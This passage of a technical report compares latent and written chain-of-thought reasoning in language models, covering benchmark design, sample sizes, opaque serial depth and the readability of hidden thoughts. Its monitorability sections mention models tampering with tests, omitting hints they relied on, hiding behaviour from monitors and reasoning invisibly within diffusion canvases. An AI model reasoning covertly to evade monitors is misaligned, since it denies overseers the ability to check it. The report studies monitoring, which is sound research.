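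A curve of accuracy against computation also shows where extra computation stops helping. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose as the number of latent thoughts per written step increased from zero to one to two. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, the Coconut models' accuracy levels off after six latent steps, while computation keeps increasing.

Each method also needs settings that suit it at every point on its curve. Schwethelm and colleagues trained several model sizes at each computing budget and compared the best looped model with the best ordinary one. The best looped models were wider, so comparing both designs at one fixed width would have put the looped models at a disadvantage. They also checked that the same learning rates, which set how large each training update is, suited both designs.

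Which method is more efficient can depend on whether we count sequential passes or total operations. In the worked example, four loops and a direct answer take fewer sequential passes than written CoT but three times as many operations. Sequential passes matter more to a person waiting for one answer, while operations matter more to a company answering millions of questions. A paper that claims greater efficiency should report both, along with measured times on the same hardware and the compute used for training.

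## Which tasks would reveal when each method wins?

To find out when latent or written reasoning wins, researchers need tasks whose difficulty they can raise in one respect at a time. The usual test sets don't allow this, and most are too small to detect differences of a few points.

### Problems with the usual test sets

Solutions in GSM8K-Aug, the enlarged version of GSM8K that many latent methods train on, have one to eight steps, according to *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026). ProntoQA problems take six steps and ProsQA problems take three to six. These ranges are too narrow to test theories about how the work grows with problem size. The number of steps in a GSM8K-Aug problem also isn't fixed, because the median problem has five valid solutions once alternatives are included.

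Wang and colleagues also criticise their own main test sets, GSM8K and GSM8K-Aug. They write that the limited data and overly simple reasoning chains may hide differences in advanced reasoning, and they plan to build a larger dataset.

Each ProsQA problem has two possible answers, so guessing shrinks the measured difference between methods. A model that solves a share s of the problems and guesses the rest scores s + (1 − s)/2. On that assumption, written CoT solved 55% of the problems to score 77.5%, and Coconut solved 94% to score 97.0%. The measured difference is half the real one, so detecting it takes roughly four times as many problems.

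Cui and colleagues add that ProsQA has simpler logic and more repetitive patterns than GSM8K, which makes shortcuts easier to learn. *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs* (2025) calls ProsQA "near-saturated" for competitive systems, so ProsQA scores do little to distinguish good methods.

Harder mathematics sets have the opposite problem, since they often suit models that write thousands of tokens. ReGuLaR scored between 6.6% and 15.6% on MATH with a single latent step, depending on the base model, and CoLaR scored between 3.7% and 10.3% with about 60. Differences between scores this low are weak evidence of how a method would do on problems within its reach.

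Written chains don't always win on hard problems, though. *Latent-GRPO* reports that latent reasoning beat them by an average of 4.27 points on difficult mathematics and science problems, using chains less than a third as long. Both methods were trained with reinforcement learning. But competition problems vary in length, branching and required precision all at once, so the average can't show which of these factors favoured latent reasoning.

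### Five properties to vary

Theory and experiment suggest five properties that should decide which method does better. The table gives a possible task for each.

| Property | Task | What to vary | What to keep fixed | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations relative to depth | Expression with 64 values | Bracketing, from a chain to a balanced tree | Number of operations | Latent steps gain |
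| Exact intermediate values | Chain of 16 operations | Number of possible values, from 3 to 50 | Length of the chain | Written steps gain |
| Branches to explore | Road map | Places within reach at each stage, from 1 to 8 | Route length and number of roads | Latent steps gain, up to a point |
| Use of randomness | Counting switch settings | Number of conditions, from 5 to 20 | Length of the question | Written steps with random draws gain |
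| Steps that are hard to word | Road map with longer place names | Tokens per name | Map and length of the question | Latent steps gain if tokens are limited |

The expression task could use a made-up operation on the digits 0 to 9, defined by a fixed table in which each digit appears once in every row and column. Every input then affects the answer, and a random guess is right 10% of the time. An expression with 64 values always has 63 operations and 63 pairs of brackets, so the question stays the same length whether the brackets form a balanced tree of depth 6 or a chain of depth 63.

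In Xu and Sato's constructions, the number of written steps grows with the number of operations, while the number of latent steps grows with the depth. If each method gets eight steps, latent reasoning should win on the tree and lose most of its lead on the chain. It may keep some of that lead because a latent model could work out what each stretch of the chain does to each of the ten possible digits, then combine the stretches in pairs. This takes far more computation per step, but a wide hidden state might have room for it.

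The second property is whether intermediate values must be exact. Zou and colleagues expect latent steps to do badly when they must. Xu and Sato's looped model scored above 99% on arithmetic with four loops, which seems to contradict this. But numbers in that task had only three possible values, so a hidden state could be quite inaccurate and still be closest to the right one. A better test would raise the number of possible values to 10 and then 50.

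A 50-value operation has 2,500 table entries, which makes it harder for both methods to learn. Researchers should therefore check accuracy on single operations first. If a latent model gets 99% of these right and its mistakes are independent, it should solve about 85% of 16-operation chains (0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85). If errors accumulate as Zou and colleagues describe, the score should be lower. Training should use one latent step per operation, so that the model has little chance to combine operations.

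The branching task varies whether a driver can reach one, two, four or eight places at each of six stages. The model has to say which of ten depots the driver can reach. Every map has the same number of places and roads, and any that the driver doesn't need are put where the driver can't reach them. The roads must also branch backwards from the depots. Otherwise, a model using written chain of thought could work back from each depot to the driver with few choices to make.

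If superposition works, the advantage of latent steps should grow as more places become reachable, until the vector can no longer represent them distinctly. The model that writes its reasoning must be trained on solutions that include dead ends, or the test will repeat ProsQA's main weakness.

*Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs* increases branching using Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Each pair of numbers has six results (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients), so there are 108 sequences of moves for three numbers, 3,888 for four and 233,280 for five. Each extra number also adds an operation and an exact intermediate value, so three of the five properties change together. The experiment compared latent systems only with one another, not with written chains.

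The randomness task is to count the switch settings that meet at least one of several conditions. An exact method that corrects for every overlap must consider 31 combinations for five conditions and about a million for 20. With Karp and Luby's sampling method, the number of draws needed grows only in proportion to the number of conditions. Repeating some conditions in the smaller problems makes all the questions the same length without changing the answers.

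If half the draws succeed, a written model needs about 400 draws to estimate the true count by sampling to within 10%, 95% of the time, so a fair test would give the latent model the same amount of computation. The test would also run the written model without random draws, which should remove its advantage if Xu and Sato's explanation is right.

The prediction about wording is the least certain of the five, because no theorem covers it. The main evidence is Wang and colleagues' molecule task, where ReGuLaR beat written CoT only when its training included drawings. The road-map version could give each place either a one-token name or a ten-token description, and pad the questions to equal length. With descriptions, a written route through six places takes about 60 tokens instead of six, while the number of latent steps stays the same. If the written model has no token limit, the difference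 may disappear.

### What existing generated benchmarks offer

There doesn't yet seem to be a benchmark built specifically to compare written and latent reasoning. Xu and Sato's set of scalable tasks comes closest. Broad comparisons often leave out latent methods. For example, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares direct answers, written CoT and groups of cooperating models.

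Some recent generated benchmarks could be adapted. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, introduce FRONTIER-4.5K, which has 1,500 problems in each of three domains:

- Symbolic composition: apply a series of transformations to symbols and variables.
- Logical inference: link several rules while ignoring irrelevant facts.
- Algorithmic reasoning: answer questions about graphs, such as the shortest path between two points.

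A program computes every answer, so no human or model has to judge it. The benchmark also leaves room for improvement on graphs. Qwen3-8B scored only 20.1% on algorithmic reasoning, compared with 88.8% on symbolic composition and 76.4% on logical inference.

Each problem has a difficulty score between 0 and 1. For graphs, that score combines the number of points, the density of links and the complexity of the question. A latent method that did better on "harder" graphs might therefore be better at handling width, depth or long inputs. The dataset records the settings behind each problem, so researchers could re-sort the problems by a single property.

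Length is a particular concern because larger graphs take more text to describe. *SPARK* measures how strongly a model's hidden states react to small disturbances, and in the graph problems this reaction depended heavily on prompt length. *SPARK* therefore compares each problem with others of similar length. A comparison of written and latent reasoning could do the same, or use questions of equal length.

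*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) proposes testing a whole family of problems instead of a fixed set. The rule stays the same while the problems grow, and a model has to answer correctly however the problem is worded. In the paper's example, the model reads statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and decides whether one person is in front of another. The number of people doubles at each step from 4 to 1,024, with 200 problems at each size and two wordings of each.

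GPT-4.1's average accuracy fell from 98.3% with four people to 73.1% with 1,024. The share of problems it got right in both wordings fell further, from 97.0% to 56.8%. Replacing "in front of" and "behind" with "left of" and "right of" lowered its accuracy on the original wording from 93.1% to 70.9%, averaged over all sizes. Wording can change a score by more than 20 points when the logic is identical, so both methods need to be tested on the same wordings.

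Adding people to the line doesn't necessarily require more reasoning in this task, because every question asks about the two ends and one statement is enough to answer it. If Amy is at one end and a statement places her in front of Bob, she must be in front of everyone. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this shortcut and treat the number of people as a measure of how much the model has to read.

For a comparison with latent reasoning, the questions could instead ask about two people in the middle of a line of 64. Each is in front of one neighbour and behind another, so no single statement gives the answer unless the two are next to each other. Researchers could vary the distance between the two people without changing the length of the text.

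### How many problems a comparison needs

Reported gains are often only a few points. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025), for instance, reports that its method beats written CoT by an average of 2.0 points with a 1B model, using chains about 5.5 times shorter. If each method answers its own random sample of problems, the number needed per method is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/δ²

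Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and δ is the difference between them. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%. If both accuracies are near 80% and differ by 2 points, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.32/0.0004, or about 6,300 problems.

GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, which gives only about a 25% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. The table shows the smallest difference that each test set can detect with 80% power when accuracy is near 80%.

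| Test set | Problems | Smallest difference, points |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Zhai's ordering task, one size | 200 | 11.2 |
| ProsQA or MATH-500 | 500 | 7.1 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 4.4 |
| FRONTIER-4.5K, one domain | 1,500 | 4.1 |
| Newly generated set | 6,300 | 2.0 |

Giving both methods the same problems can reduce these numbers. Problems that both methods solve, or that both fail, don't favour either one. McNemar's test uses only the problems that exactly one method gets right and asks whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would. If d is the share of such problems, the number needed is about

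n = 7.84 × (d − δ²)/δ²

Suppose 6% of the problems are solved only by the latent model and 4% only by the written model. The methods then disagree on 10% of the problems, and detecting the 2-point difference in accuracy takes about 2,000 problems.

| Problems that exactly one method solves | Problems needed to detect 2 points |
|---|---|
| 32% (unrelated mistakes) | 6,300 |
| 20% | 3,900 |
| 10% | 2,000 |
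| 6% | 1,200 |

GSM8K would therefore be large enough only if fewer than 7% of its problems were solved by just one of the two methods, which is unlikely for methods that work so differently. Even a single model's results can differ far more between two wordings of the same problems. In Jiang and Zhai's test of 1,800 problems, GPT-5-mini solved 278 only in the original wording and 314 only in the other wording. Chance could easily explain that 2-point difference (McNemar's test, p ≈ 0.14).

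Error margins in published tables may cover only part of the uncertainty. Wang and colleagues report 34.9% ± 0.26 for ReGuLaR on GSM8K-Aug, based on five runs with different random seeds. That margin measures how much the score varies between runs on the same problems. With 1,319 test problems, the choice of problems alone adds a margin of about 2.6 points, ten times as wide. When researchers compare two methods on the same problems, they can estimate this uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random sets of problems and recalculating the difference, as Jiang and Zhai do.

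Adding test problems doesn't help with differences between training runs. If a method's accuracy varies by several points from run to run, the only remedy is to train it more than once.

### A small test plan

A first study could cover operations relative to depth, exact values and branching. It would train four versions of the same small model, five times each: one with written steps, one with continuous thoughts, one with loops, and a control trained on the latent curriculum with pause tokens instead of continuous thoughts.

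Researchers should run a pilot first, because a 12-layer network might evaluate a tree of depth 6 in a single pass. They would make the problems larger, or the network shallower, until the control scored close to chance. If the control never scored that low, the task couldn't show whether latent steps help.

In the table, the "lead" is the latent model's accuracy minus the written model's, so it is negative if writing does better.

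| Task | Sizes | Result that favours latent steps | Result that favours written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressions with 64 values, eight steps per method | Depth 6, 12, 25 and 63 | Lead at least 10 points larger at depth 6 than at 63 | No latent lead at depth 6 |
| Chains of 16 operations, one step per operation | 3, 10 and 50 possible values | Lead falls by less than 10 points from 3 values to 50 | Lead falls by at least 10 points from 3 values to 50 |
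| Road maps with six stages, equal computation | 1, 2, 4 and 8 places within reach | Lead at least 10 points larger with 8 places than with 1 | Lead grows by less than 10 points |

The study needs 11,000 test problems, with 1,000 new ones for each of the 11 sizes. It would then have almost a 90% chance of detecting a 10-point change in the lead between two sizes, even if accuracy is near 50% and the two methods' mistakes are unrelated. To conclude that the change is less than 10 points, the whole 95% confidence interval should lie below 10. Otherwise, a large change that was missed because of noise could be mistaken for a small one.

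A latent model should also beat the pause-token control by at least 10 points before we attribute its gain to the latent steps. The expression task needs a second round with 64 steps per method, because a written chain can't record 63 operations in eight steps. With 64 steps, written CoT should do well on every expression shape. If the latent model's advantage disappears in this round, it came from speed rather than ability.

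How the lead changes with branching matters more than its size at any one point. Suppose the latent model is 12 points ahead on every road map, whether one place or eight are within reach. Latent reasoning would be the better choice for that task, but branching couldn't explain the lead, because it is just as large when there is nothing to search.

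## How can readability be measured separately from ability?

Accuracy scores don't measure how well people can follow a model's reasoning. Researchers call this monitorability, meaning how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour from its written reasoning. For example, a developer might read the chain of thought to catch a coding model that tampers with its tests instead of fixing the program. Written and latent reasoning are hard to compare on monitorability because changes that affect readability usually affect ability too.

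### Why ability and readability change together

Deleting a written step removes both its words and the forward passes that produced them, while adding a continuous thought restores only a forward pass. In Hao and colleagues' GSM8K results, GPT-2's accuracy halved when the curriculum removed all the text, and adding continuous thoughts recovered more than half of the loss. Comparing only written CoT with Coconut would show the net change in accuracy, but not the separate loss and recovery.

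A model can also become less readable without a change in architecture, as GPT-2 did when staged training taught it to solve ProsQA problems with neither written nor latent steps. Larger models may develop the same ability without staged training, in which case an observer has less to read because the model has improved. According to work cited in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), recent leading models increasingly combine several facts in a single forward pass and can complete longer tasks without chain of thought.

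### When the written reasons are not the real ones

Written reasoning isn't always informative either. In one common test, researchers give a model a question along with a hint about the answer, then check whether models that follow the hint mention it. Studies reviewed in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) found that reasoning models mention the hint more often than other models, but far from always.

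Suppose the spoons problem came with a note that the teacher expects 15. A model could write 21/7 = 3 and 5 × 3 = 15 without mentioning the note. Both equations are correct, but a reader couldn't tell whether the model would have given the same answer without the note.

A chain can also carry information that people don't see in its words. One test is to paraphrase the chain and let the model continue from the paraphrase. If the model relies only on the ordinary meaning of the text, its accuracy should stay the same. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that accuracy can also drop for harmless reasons, such as unfamiliar phrasing, so some researchers first train the model briefly on paraphrased chains.

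### Answers that form before the text ends

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a written chain a model needs before it can answer. Three reasoning models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, attempted the same problems in 11 languages. The easier set had 250 school mathematics problems, and the harder set came from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

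Each model first wrote a full chain. Liu and colleagues then kept only the first 10%, 20% or more of its sentences and made the model answer immediately. They also checked whether the right answer already appeared in the kept text, since the model could copy it. If a is the accuracy at a given cut-off and g is the share of correct answers that already appear in the kept text, then a(1 − g) is the share of all problems that the model solved without seeing the answer there.

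The table averages both quantities over all the cut-offs, from no text to the full chain, and gives them in per cent.

| Model and language | School maths, correct | School maths, correct and answer not in text | AIME, correct | AIME, correct and answer not in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, English | 52 | 38 | 10 | 3 |
| 7B, Swahili | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 32B, English | 75 | 53 | 18 | 6 |
| 32B, Chinese | 70 | 45 | 13 | 3 |
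| 32B, Swahili | 38 | 30 | 1 | 0 |

The larger model solved many more school problems before the answer appeared, and both models did much better in English than in Swahili. On AIME, early answers were rare in every language.

Liu and colleagues conclude that on easier problems the text mainly brings out an answer the model has already computed. The test doesn't establish this, because the model may finish the calculation only when forced to answer. If the spoons chain stops after "21/7 = 3", the model can multiply 3 by 5 in one forward pass. It would get the right answer early, but it would still have needed the written 3. Only answers given with no text avoid this problem, and they accounted for about 20% of the school problems in English, French and Chinese. Some of those answers may come from memory, since Liu and colleagues found signs that the models had partly memorised the problems.

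Smaller models with terser chains show the opposite pattern. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Connor Dilgren and Sarah Wiegreffe removed steps from the end of GPT-2's chains on GSM8K-style problems. On average, the model needed 98% of its steps to give the same answer as with the full chain. These chains were bare equations with little to cut, whereas current reasoning models often check and repeat their work. How much a chain contributes therefore depends on the model, the problem and the style of writing.

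### Is the text the reasoning or a record of it?

Wang argues that researchers should treat hidden states, and not the written chain, as the main object of study even in ordinary language models. The argument separates three things that most experiments change together: the meaning of the written steps, the hidden states that carry intermediate results, and the amount of sequential computation. Wang proposes an experiment with six conditions to tell them apart:

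- an unchanged baseline;
- a change to the meaning of the written steps;
- a control with as much text but without the relevant meaning;
- a targeted change to the hidden states;
- a sham change to the hidden states, at the same cost;
- extra computation with no targeted change to either.

If the targeted change to the text has an effect and its control doesn't, the model's performance depends partly on what the text means. The same reasoning applies to changes in the hidden states. If extra computation alone recovers most of the gain, that much can be explained without either the text's meaning or the content of the hidden states.

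In tests on three models, methods that act on hidden states did best on a revised version of GSM8K, by 1.9 points at equal compute. Damaging the text while preserving the relevant hidden states did 4.9 points less harm than damaging those states while preserving the text. Written plans did best on HotpotQA, by 2.3 points, and extra computation did best on competition mathematics, by 3.4 points.

These leads are small for test sets of this size, although the winners were the same for all three models. Wang also made success on the HotpotQA task depend on a written plan, so the result for text there is unsurprising. The evidence supports the paper's title less well than it supports Wang's more modest claim that hidden states are a sensible default for explaining ordinary problem solving.

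Text can be useful to an observer even if most of the reasoning happens elsewhere. Tomek Korbak and colleagues argue this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which describes reading the chain as a new but fragile opportunity for safety. Brown-Cohen and colleagues build on one of their arguments, that a long enough sequential computation has to leave a trace in the text because tokens are a standard transformer's only route from the top layer back to the bottom. The argument applies best to hard tasks. In tests where a model could succeed only by using chain of thought, it struggled to hide its behaviour from a monitor.

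Ordinary development decisions could remove this opportunity. Reinforcement learning rewards chains that lead to correct answers, whether or not people can understand the chains. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that its influence so far has been weaker than that of earlier training on human text, but they warn that much more reinforcement learning could make chains harder to read. If developers switched to latent reasoning, models would no longer need to write their steps down.

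### Reading Coconut's and CODI's thoughts

Unwritten steps may still be readable with the right tools. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to recover whole solutions from the thoughts of the GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI. They multiplied each thought by the model's output matrix, as if the model were about to write a token, and kept the ten most likely tokens. They did this only for arithmetic because neither model needed its thoughts for the logic datasets.

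In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and the goal is to find how long 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus take. The known solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The search starts from the 70 in the answer and looks for 30 and 40 in the top-ten lists at earlier positions. It then looks for 10 and 3 before the 30, and for 5 and 8 before the 40. It succeeds only if it finds every number in a valid order. In a looser version, numbers from the question count as found.

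The table shows how often the search found at least one known solution, in per cent.

| | Coconut, right answers | Coconut, wrong answers | CODI, right answers | CODI, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every number must appear in the thoughts | 65 | 24 | 8 | 4 |
| Numbers from the question count as found | 93 | 36 | 71 | 24 |

CODI's thoughts seem to hold intermediate results but not the numbers in the question, which the model can look up through attention. The looser version is therefore fairer to CODI, but it is also easier to pass, because in a two-step problem the thoughts only have to contain one intermediate result. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for solutions to five other problems with the same number of steps, they found at least one in only 7% of cases for Coconut and 2% for CODI.

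A stricter control would use wrong calculations made from the question's own numbers. In the Carmen example, the top-ten lists also contain 80, which is 10 × 8 but isn't part of the solution, so a number's presence in the lists doesn't prove that the model used it.

Success also fell as solutions got longer, from 99% at two steps to 38% at five for Coconut and from 85% to 20% for CODI. The five-step figures come from only 13 and 20 problems. Some failures came from the search, which missed valid solutions that weren't on its list and handled multi-token numbers poorly. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore regard their results as a lower limit on how readable the thoughts are.

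The more serious limitation for monitoring is that the search needs a known solution. If an observer already knows how to solve the problem, finding the expected steps behind a right answer adds little. A monitor would be most useful when the model makes a mistake, which the monitor would then have to identify. But the search looks for the correct solution even when the answer is wrong. It found that solution behind 36% of Coconut's wrong answers, which shows that the model had represented the right numbers but doesn't explain why it answered incorrectly.

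### Measuring the longest unreadable computation

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest sequential computation it can do without passing through an interpretable intermediate step. They study this depth instead of trying to read the model's hidden states.

The definition treats the whole process of answering as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The researcher marks some points in the circuit as readable, including the input and the output. In an ordinary language model, every written token is readable too. For each readable point u, let f be the function that computes it from the readable points before it. The opaque serial depth is then

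max over u of [min over circuits C for f of (longest path in C)]

The minimum is needed because the same function can have both deep and shallow circuits. The circuits must also be of reasonable size, because otherwise a huge table listing every input and its output would make any function look shallow.

We can illustrate the counting with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron applies a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

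- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies the ReLU, for a depth of 2.
- The second layer multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds and applies the ReLU, for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies and adds four numbers in two rounds, for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. With eight neurons per layer, each sum would take one more round, raising the total to 11. Adding another layer of four neurons would raise it to 13. Widening layers therefore adds much less depth than adding layers does, as in the earlier results on expressivity.

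Nobody can find the shortest circuit for a real language model, but any circuit that works gives an upper limit on the shortest one's length. For Google's 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues get a limit of 4,370 + 8 log₂T, where T is the number of tokens. At the longest input, about 32,000 tokens, this is 4,490. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the limit is 11,662.

Writing a longer chain hardly changes these figures, because the count restarts at every token. Pause tokens hardly change them either, since the model processes them in parallel. With six continuous thoughts, the count would run through seven forward passes without restarting, reaching about 31,000 for a model like the smallest Gemma 3 if nobody can read the thoughts. Running every layer four times per token would roughly quadruple the depth.

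Opaque serial depth limits how much hidden sequential reasoning is possible, but it doesn't measure how much takes place. For example, staged training made GPT-2 much more accurate on ProsQA without changing its depth. A model could also have hundreds of latent steps and use none of them, so the removal and noise tests are still necessary.

Small differences in depth may also come from how researchers count. For Gemma 3, an automatic calculator gives results about 28% higher than counting by hand. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, probably have lower depth than ordinary ones, but they compared a 28-layer example with a 48-layer model. In the newer Gemma 4 family, Engels and colleagues' upper limit on depth is 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model and 13,750 for a larger ordinary one.

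### Who decides what counts as readable?

The result depends heavily on which points the researcher marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether people, or a second model standing in for them, can use the information at a point to answer questions about the model's reasoning. The other is to look at how the model was trained. A point's contents are likely to be understandable if training mainly pushed the model to imitate human text there, but may not be if training mainly rewarded usefulness to later layers.

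Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the second idea into stricter rules. A point counts as readable only if it meets three conditions:

- The model learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images, in its initial training.
- Nobody has since widened the range of possible outputs, for example by allowing vectors or adding tokens with no human meaning.
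- Nobody has changed the model so that it treats the tokens as another kind of data, such as a code for its hidden states.

The training signal also must not pass back through such a point, whereas in Coconut it passes back through every thought. An engineer can check all this from the design and training plan before training begins.

The two sets of rules disagree about some designs.

| What the model passes on between steps | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
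|---|---|---|
| Ordinary written tokens | Readable | Readable |
| Written tokens that training has made garbled | Possibly unreadable | Readable |
| Averages of several token embeddings, as in Soft Thinking | Readable | Unreadable |
| Continuous thoughts, as in Coconut | Probably unreadable | Unreadable |

Sheffield and colleagues deliberately count garbled text as readable. They want a figure that developers can use when deciding what to build, and nobody can know before training whether a chain will stay legible. The drawback is that a model whose chain has turned into nonsense still gets a low depth, so its developers also need to test whether people can understand the text.

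Sheffield and colleagues also count differently, letting a single operation be any function of two 32-bit values, so several steps often merge into one. Their upper limit for the smallest Gemma 3 model is 1,954, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 4,490 for the same model. A depth figure is therefore meaningful only in comparison with others counted by the same rules, and Sheffield and colleagues recommend that developers who keep their designs secret report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth.

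They also acknowledge that their depth measure counts operations too simple to do any reasoning on their own. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model, repeatedly rescales small groups of 16 numbers in each layer, which adds about 12,200 to its depth over 61 layers. Such errors are small compared with the effect of replacing a long written chain with vectors. With 1,000 continuous thoughts, the depth would be roughly 1,000 times that of a single forward pass.

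### DiffusionGemma as a test case

DiffusionGemma, which Google released in 2026, shows how much the judgement about readability matters. It is a text diffusion model, so it starts with 256 random tokens, called a canvas, and revises them all together in up to 48 rounds instead of writing from left to right. For longer outputs, it finishes one canvas and then begins the next.

Between rounds, the model passes on the current tokens and one vector for each position. As in Soft Thinking, each vector is an average of token embeddings weighted by probability, so it can represent several possible words at once.

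Engels and colleagues calculated the depth twice and compared it with that of the Gemma 4 model on which DiffusionGemma is based.

| | Upper limit on depth | Multiple of Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1.0 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the states between rounds are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last two rows are for the same model with the same weights, and differ only in the assumption about the states between rounds. The 28.6 figure is a worst case, because DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which would make it about seven to ten times as deep as Gemma 4.

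Engels and colleagues then tested whether the states are readable. They first removed most of the information from the vectors, keeping only the probabilities of the eight most likely tokens at each position, or only those of tokens with a probability of at least 3%. In both cases, the model did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science tests, so it didn't need the removed information for these tasks.

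They also classified the remaining tokens for 800 prompts from real users. With the 3% cut-off, more than 85% of the tokens were identical or similar to a word that ended up within ten places of the same position. Most of the intermediate content therefore seems to be guesses at the final text. But the category is broad, since a token counts as similar if it is among the 50 closest in meaning to any of those nearby words. With the eight-token rule, many tokens fitted no category, especially in later rounds. Engels and colleagues suspect these are noise but can't rule out hidden reasoning.

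Some intermediate tokens matter even though they never appear in the output, so someone who reads only the finished text can miss a step the model needed. In one test, DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence similar to the Fibonacci numbers and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In some runs, it wrote the 3, used it to work out the later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold".

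Reading the intermediate states would reveal that step, but it would mean reading about 33,000 tokens for every 256 in the output (eight tokens for each of 256 positions, over 16 rounds). The order is also harder to follow. When asked to give the number of perfect squares between 400 and 800 before explaining it, the model first wrote 9, then filled in the explanation and corrected the answer to 8.

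In direct tests of monitorability, DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 did about equally well. Some tests changed the prompt and asked a monitor to detect the change from the model's reasoning. Others asked the monitor which method the model had used to solve a problem. DiffusionGemma writes one canvas after another, and most responses took many canvases, so much of its reasoning was in ordinary text. But because the monitor saw only the finished text, the tests could have missed reasoning hidden within a single canvas.

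Sheffield and colleagues still classify DiffusionGemma as a deep model, because their rules exclude its vectors whether or not researchers can decode them. They expect decoding to work less well as models get larger. Engels and colleagues are also somewhat cautious, because DiffusionGemma's design pulls its vectors towards ordinary word embeddings, and different training could produce vectors that are much harder to read.

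### Four figures instead of one

A comparison of written and latent reasoning should report accuracy, compute, opaque serial depth and decoding success separately, because a method can do well on one and badly on another. The table reports all four for Dilgren and Wiegreffe's GPT-2 models on GSM8K. Depth is the number of sequential forward passes between readable points, and decoding success comes from the looser search.

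| | Accuracy, % | Tokens and thoughts per answer | Depth if thoughts are unreadable | Depth if thoughts are readable | Solution decoded, right answers, % | Solution decoded, wrong answers, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-CoT baseline | 16.8 | 3.2 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Written CoT | 41.6 | 31.0 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Coconut | 33.1 | 9.2 | 7 | 1 | 93 | 36 |
| CODI | 42.2 | 12.3 | 7 | 1 | 71 | 24 |

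CODI is as accurate as written CoT at well under half the length, so it is the better choice if only accuracy and length matter. But the search recovers fewer of CODI's solutions than of Coconut's, and a user who needs to check wrong answers would be better off with written equations.

The dashes for written CoT mark missing evidence. Its text needs no decoding, but it can still be an imperfect guide to what the model did. To compare the methods fairly, researchers should give an observer either the written chain or the decoded thoughts and ask the same questions about both. For example, they could choose problems with two valid solutions and ask which one the model used, or add a hint to half the problems and ask which answers depended on it. They would need to establish the true answers independently, such as by running the model with and without the hint.

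A second observer should see only the question and the final answer. If this observer predicts the model's method correctly 60% of the time, and one who also sees the thoughts does so 65% of the time, the thoughts add only five percentage points. Without this baseline, any thoughts would look readable on easy problems, because an observer could work out the solution without them.

The observer test should also use problems that both models solve, and report results separately for problems that both get wrong. Otherwise, a stronger model might look more readable because it makes fewer mistakes, and mistakes are harder to explain. The stronger model may still need fewer steps on the same problems, so researchers should repeat the test on harder problems, where both models depend on their intermediate steps.

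## What can be learned from GPT-6 Astra, a deployed model reported to loop its layers?

Most of the experiments so far used small research models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a leading commercial model that reportedly loops some of its layers. In tests, it was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model it is usually compared with, and its reasoning was harder to monitor. OpenAI also changed the training, so comparing the two models can't show whether the loops caused either difference.

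### What is known about the architecture

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth. Its source was an unnamed person with knowledge of the model's development, according to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* ("Neuralese" is a nickname for machine reasoning that people can't read.)

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. He replied that the depth of its computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", OpenAI's leading model of 2023. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI 'Thinks.'*, he called the reporting "confused" without explaining what was wrong with it. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...* that Pachocki promised to share more about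 the architecture later. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main safety document for the model, doesn't name the architecture.

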